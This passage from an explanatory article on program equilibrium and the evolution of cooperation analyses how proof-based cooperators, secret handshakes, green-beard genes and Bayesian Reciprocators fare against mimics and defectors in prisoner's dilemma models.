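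Duclaux and colleagues measure how much a signal reduces uncertainty about which of three types the opponent is. A signal that is right 65% of the time removes about 19% of that uncertainty, and one that is right 90% of the time removes about 64%. Cooperation in this model therefore survives with far less information than reading all of the code would give.

### Starting from a population of defectors

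In the hardest test for FDT agents, Topper started with nine DefectBots for every FDT agent. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about 9 to 1. With mutation, FDT agents gradually became more common, began to cooperate with each other when the two types were about equal in number, and then took over.

This result doesn't fit the formula in the same paper. With a 90% signal and a 10% share of FDT agents, a signal of "FDT" is right two times out of three. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 4.6 and defecting 4.0, so the FDT agents should have cooperated from the start and spread without mutation. The simulation must have differed from the formula. If the formula is right, FDT agents need mutation to spread only while their share is below about 6.5%. Mutation at the simulated rate would raise their share past that level in about 200 generations, even from zero.

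It would do so because mutation produces FDT agents as often as DefectBots. That is a strong assumption for such a complicated type, as it was for FairBots.

### What Topper's agents can't test

Topper's model includes mutation, but its FDT agents resemble PrudentBot more than FairBot, because they defect against CooperateBots. A CooperateBot gets only 1.3 from an FDT agent, while FDT agents get 6.7 from each other, so CooperateBots can't accumulate by drift. FDT agents also can't drift into a less careful type, as PrudentBots can drift into FairBots, because the model has no fourth type that cooperates with both FDT agents and CooperateBots.

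Drift would have little effect even with such a type. About ten agents mutate in each generation, one for every ten births, so some DefectBots are almost always present to exploit any unprotected cooperators. The objection holds only if DefectBots are absent for long periods.

Topper acknowledges another flaw. Even in a population of only FDT agents, an agent defects when its signal about the opponent is wrong, so 19% of games do not end in mutual cooperation. He would prefer agents that act on their overall belief about the opponent. But if such agents were nearly certain that everyone was an FDT agent, they would ignore the signal and cooperate even with a DefectBot. The DefectBot would get 10 from each of them, while they would get 7 from each other, so DefectBots would spread until the signal affected the agents' choices again. Part of the objection would then return, because a population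 that rarely met defectors would have stopped guarding against them.

Finally, no agent can choose the signal it sends. A DefectBot that could send the "FDT" signal as reliably as a real FDT agent would get 9.4 from each FDT agent instead of 4.3.

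## Imitators, hidden code and how such agents could arise

Unlike Topper's FDT agents, real cooperators have no guarantee that defectors cannot copy their signals. Organisms do not exchange source code, so they rarely have anything better than signals to go on. A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement pointed out that most real cooperation involves kinship, repetition or reputation, and that people seldom meet a stranger whose code they can reliably read. Relatives share genes, so helping a relative can spread the helper's own genes. Partners who meet again can punish a defection, and so can third parties who hear about it. These mechanisms do not require anyone to predict a choice in a single unobserved game.

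Transparency comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but that we predict each other often enough to count as "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent than people, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

Heller and Mohlin (2015) study another partial view of a partner, in which players see a limited amount of its past behaviour before a single game. Defection is evolutionarily stable however much the players can observe, while cooperation is stable only in some versions of the dilemma. Free access to code favours cooperators more, because FairBots can drift into a population of DefectBots and then gain from meeting each other.

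### The secret handshake

A mutant in a population of DefectBots could show a recognisable sign, cooperate with anyone who shows the same sign, and defect against everyone else. Robson (1990) called this a secret handshake in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. A mimic shows the sign and always defects. The table gives the standard payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | DefectBot | Handshaker | Mimic |
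|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Handshaker** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Mimic** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let h be the share of handshakers and m the share of mimics. On average, a DefectBot earns 1, a handshaker 1 + h − m, and a mimic 1 + 2h. Before any mimics appear, handshakers earn h more than DefectBots, the same advantage FairBots have when reading is free. But a mimic earns h + m more than a handshaker, so once mimics arrive, they replace the handshakers and everyone defects again.

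Robson concludes that a handshake can bring cooperation to the one-shot dilemma only temporarily. It works better in a coordination game, where both players do best by making the same choice. There, a handshake can move a population from a worse shared choice to a better one, and a mimic that then chose differently would only hurt itself.

Once mimics have replaced the handshakers, a handshake with a new sign can start the process again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, study this cycle with a sign that lowers the sender's payoff. As mutation becomes very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. Switching between cooperation and defection then takes little time compared with the wait for the next successful mutant, which is a mimic if the population is cooperating and a new handshaker if it is defecting.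 If the two waits are about equally long, each phase takes up about half the time. In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last for long periods. A larger gain from exploiting a cooperator generally made cooperation rarer, but in some cases more common.

### Green beards

Biologists call the same idea the green-beard effect, which William Hamilton proposed in 1964 and Richard Dawkins named in 1976. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a gene that makes its carriers grow a green beard and cooperate with anyone who has one. People without the gene cannot grow the beard.

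When two carriers meet, the gene spreads most if both cooperate, so in terms of copies of the gene they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are numbers of offspring, the pair has 4 in total when both cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do. Each carrier would have more offspring by defecting, but the gene would have fewer copies overall.

This holds only if nobody else can grow the beard. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation (2011)* points out that a successful sign may spread until everyone has it. The sign then no longer distinguishes anyone, and individuals who show it without cooperating can exploit the rest.

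Researchers disagree about how often green beards occur in nature. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) cites two candidates. In budding yeast, the gene *FLO1* makes cells clump together, preferentially with others of their own type. In social amoebae, cooperation depends on whether the partners carry compatible variants of a recognition gene. The yeast example looks fairly hard to fake, because the adhesion that identifies a carrier is also its contribution to the clump.

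Signs can also stay useful by changing faster than mimics can follow. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a model in which agents play only with others who share their tag. At any time there are a few mostly cooperative groups, so average cooperation is high, but the common tags keep changing. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space (2008)* reports that earlier work on tags generally found cooperation harder to obtain when everyone can meet everyone.

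Kroumi gives a precise condition for cooperation in such well-mixed populations. Each individual has a position in a space of visible traits, and a cooperator helps another individual with probability e^(−αd), where d is the distance between them and α measures how sharply the cooperator discriminates. The helper loses c and the recipient gains b. Under weak selection, cooperators make up more than half the population on average if b/c exceeds a threshold. The threshold is high when traits rarely mutate, and it falls with more frequent mutation, sharper discrimination or more trait dimensions.

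With the standard payoffs, c is 1 and b is 2. Kroumi's formulas then imply that, in the most favourable case, cooperation is favoured if the whole population produces more than about 0.65 new signs per generation. In this case, recognition is exact, every trait mutation produces a new sign, and strategies rarely mutate. The threshold is modest, but it rises if strategies mutate often, since this would supply mimics.

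### When nobody can see a change in conduct

Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about programs with limited information explains why mimics are so damaging. It applies when both players have undetectable deviations, meaning that for every program a player might submit, every input it might receive and every action, some other program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on that input.

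If any program can be replaced by one that looks the same but defects, and neither player randomises, mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose two programs cooperate, and one player switches to such a lookalike. The opponent's program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 3 instead of 2.

A mimic is such a replacement. If others can see only a beard, a handshake or a word in the code, and a defector can show it too, cooperation based on that sign is not an equilibrium. A more elaborate sign does not help if mimics can copy it just as well.

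Testing a program from the outside has a similar weakness. If the opponent sees only how the program acts on certain test inputs, the program can behave well on those and defect on all others. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real game.

The theorem is about equilibria and doesn't establish how long a population takes to stop cooperating. If a mimic can arise only through several unlikely mutations, a handshake could last a very long time. A green-beard gene is secure as long as mutation cannot separate the beard from the behaviour.

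### Why a proof is harder to fake than a label

A mimic cannot pass FairBot's test and then defect, because a sound proof system proves only what is true. CliqueBot's comparison of complete texts gives the same protection, since the complete text determines what a program does. The tournament entries that searched for a single word had no such protection. The recogniser can exploit JustBot because a proof about a match other than the one being played protects no better than a label.

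All this assumes that a program runs the code it displays, which the rules of the program game guarantee. An organism or a company might display FairBot's code while following DefectBot's, and the displayed code would then be no more reliable a signal than a beard. Suppose FairBots detect such a forgery with probability v and defect when they do. Among FairBots, a forger earns 3(1 − v) + v = 3 − 2v, while a FairBot earns 2. Forgers do better than FairBots if v is below 1/2. A check that catches forgeries slightly more than half the time is therefore enough to protect the population, but FairBots need some such check because they can't detect a forgery by reasoning about the displayed code alone.

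### What half a proof-searcher is worth

Even if proof-based cooperators would be safe from mimics, they would first have to evolve. Complex traits evolve through intermediate stages, and each stage must either do at least about as well as the one before or spread by luck.

A DupocBot with a very short limit might be able to prove that CooperateBot cooperates but little else. It gets 1 against DefectBot and 1 against its own copy, as a DefectBot would against the same opponents. Against CooperateBot it gets 2, while DefectBot gets 3. If CooperateBots make up a share c of the population, this DupocBot therefore earns c less on average than a DefectBot, even if the search itself carries no penalty. Proof search brings a benefit only when the limit is long enough for two copies to prove each other's cooperation and there is another copy to meet.

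Raising the limit of an existing DupocBot takes only a small change to one number. Evolving the first DupocBot is harder, because it needs parts such as a proof checker, a way to represent other programs, and a way to refer to its own text. Selection could produce these parts gradually if they were useful for something else, such as predicting prey or planning. Otherwise, nothing in the game favours them until the whole program works. CliqueBot is much simpler and so more likely to appear first, but a population of CliqueBots defects against every later improvement.

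Simulation can develop by degrees. Imagine a program that usually defects but sometimes follows the rule of Oesterheld's simulator, and let a be the overall probability that it simulates its opponent and copies the result. In a population of such programs, a mutant copies slightly more often and so cooperates slightly more, by an amount δ. This costs it δ. Its opponents simulate it too, and copy the extra cooperation with probability a, which gives the mutant 2aδ. Its net gain is

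(2a − 1)δ.

Selection therefore favours more copying only if a is already above 1/2. Below that, it favours less copying, and a population of DefectBots starts with a at zero.

Relatives could help a population across this gap. *The Strategic Reference Gene (2018)* describes a "mirror effect" in which two relatives who carry the same gene for cooperation both express it, so a carrier meets cooperation more often than chance would produce. Suppose a mutant simulator meets a copy of itself in a share R of its matches and ordinary members of the population in the rest. Slightly more copying then pays if

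R > (1 − 2a)/(2 − a).

| Probability of copying, a | Share of matches with copies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 or more | none |

Kinship could thus start the process and then become unnecessary. The first stage requires a high R, about what full siblings would have if they met only each other. A complete FairBot needs a much lower R. If reading source code lowers its payoff by ε, a rare FairBot among DefectBots earns 1 + R − ε, so it spreads if R is above ε. With ε = 0.1, it breaks even when one match in ten is against a copy. This lower threshold applies only once a complete FairBot exists, so it does not help to build the first one.

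### How superrationality might have evolved

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld gives a similar argument for the evolution of superrationality. He imagines a planet that regularly creates near copies of its inhabitants. The copies play games like the prisoner's dilemma with each other, and those that earn more leave more copies. Agents that cooperate with close copies and defect against unrelated agents do better there than causal agents, who always defect. Oesterheld thinks Earth resembles this planet in some ways, since reproduction and upbringing create people who are somewhat alike.

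Yet he finds little sign that people reason this way, and cites the answers Hofstadter's friends gave. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated. When they did not know, they defected only 63% of the time.

A purely causal reasoner would defect in all three cases. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the other player's has a reason to cooperate only while they don't know what the other player chose. The pattern therefore fits superrationality but not simple reciprocity, which would make cooperation most common after the other player had cooperated. The usual explanation is that people reason badly under uncertainty, and Oesterheld himself leans towards the view that people lack strong superrational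 intuitions.

He suggests two reasons why selection might not have produced them. People rarely play one-shot games against someone they know to be very similar to themselves, and in repeated games ordinary reciprocity is enough. Where cooperation with similar individuals was beneficial, selection could have hard-wired it, as in CliqueBot. Both reasons support the objection, because they suggest that simpler alternatives to proof-based or superrational cooperation exist wherever it would be useful.

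### Partly visible dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that people disposed to cooperate with others like themselves can do better than people who always pursue their own advantage, as long as others can partly see which disposition a person has. This is a much weaker condition than being able to read an agent's code.

With the standard payoffs, let r be the share of such conditional cooperators. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for one of its own kind with probability q. The average payoffs are:

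- conditional cooperator: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- defector: 1 + 2rq

Conditional cooperators do better than defectors if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, q is the chance that a defector fools one, and r is their share of the population. When they make up half the population, p has to be more than three times q. At 10% the ratio has to exceed 11, and at 1% it has to exceed 101. Partly visible dispositions can therefore sustain cooperation that already exists, but they help much less when cooperators are rare.

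The argument also depends on defectors being unable to fake the disposition. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and anger show in ways that people find hard to control. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that someone who could fake the emotion would get the cooperation without keeping the commitment, and that poker players and con artists seem able to fake it. Free choice of partners increases the pressure both to fake and to detect faking, since people then have a reason to advertise that they cooperate. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* treats this freedom as a precondition for any interest in reading other people's minds or manipulating them.

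The LessWrong post nevertheless sketches a route from tit for tat to something like timeless decision theory. Repeated games reward reciprocity. Emotional commitments and reputation then make it useful to predict what others will do. Defecting against a cooperator looks exploitative, but defecting against a defector looks prudent, so the best reputation goes to people who correctly predict a partner's move and match it. Among people who predict well, individuals benefit from making their own cooperation predictable. Each stage is useful on its own, unlike the half-built proof-searcher. But the post has no model, and it relies on competition between groups to keep reputation working, which it presents only as a possibility.

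### Agents that infer motives

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, did build and simulate agents that predict one another. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by the probability that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ.

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are payoffs, and Bᵢⱼ is agent i's belief that agent j has the same values. If helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, as in the standard payoffs, the agent helps when this belief is above 1/2. If helping raises the other player's payoff by 5, a belief above 1/5 is enough.

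The agent starts with a belief of 1/2 and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches others act. A refusal to help usually suggests selfishness, but refusing someone who has just refused to help may be fair retaliation. To tell the difference, the agent has to consider what the other player believed at the time. This could lead to a regress of beliefs about beliefs, like the regress of programs that simulate each other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having each pair of players keep one shared set of beliefs, based on what both have seen.

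Bayesian Reciprocators played in populations of ten with selfish agents and unconditional altruists. The costs, benefits and available actions varied between games, and agents sometimes acted by mistake.

| Setting | Selfish agents did best | Bayesian Reciprocators did best |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, seen only by those involved | Fewer than three rounds | Three rounds or more |
| Nine rounds, with more or fewer mistakes | Error rate of about 0.3 or more | Error rate below 0.3 |
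| One meeting per pair | Others rarely saw it | Others often saw it |
| One meeting per pair, always seen | Observers misread at least 7.5% of actions | Observers misread fewer |

The agents also did better than tit for tat and other well-known strategies across most of the repeated prisoner's dilemmas tested.

A Bayesian Reciprocator resembles a proof-based cooperator in some ways. It cooperates with agents whose cooperation depends on its own in the same way, and it recognises them by what they do instead of by a label. But its evidence is past behaviour, so in a single game with a stranger whom nobody has watched, it has only its starting belief, which a selfish stranger can exploit. These results therefore support cooperation through repetition and reputation, which the commenter on LaVictoire's announcement had already accepted. The simulations also introduce fully formed Bayesian Reciprocators,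 so they show how well such agents do once they exist, but not how selection could produce them.

Recognition can help even without such complex inference. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov describes simulations in which a population fell into universal defection within about 500 generations when agents treated every opponent alike. When agents could treat different kinds of opponent differently, cooperation emerged without any further mechanism. One group would dominate until a new mutant displaced it, and then another period of stability began. The simulations did not include agents that disguise themselves, which Morozov leaves to future research.

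### Selection and design

Half-built proof-searchers are an obstacle for blind selection, but a programmer can write all of FairBot at once and can reuse a proof checker built for another purpose. The stages that would lose to DefectBot never have to compete. Because reading code uses resources, FairBots need a minimum share of the population to succeed. Programmers can get them past it without luck or relatives by releasing many copies together or persuading others to do the same. If a population loses its FairBots, somebody can write them again.

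The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes programs that the philosopher Peter Danielson designed to do well against a variety of likely opponents. They cooperate with copies of themselves, and one also exploits unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does.

Programmers who design such agents still have a reason to forge source code. A programmer who can show one text and run another can deviate without being detected, so other players need independent evidence of which program is running. When reading source code lowers a program's payoff, programmers who expect to meet FairBots also have a reason to submit CooperateBot. If users copy the programs with the highest payoffs, selection acts on designed programs too, although it did not have to produce them.
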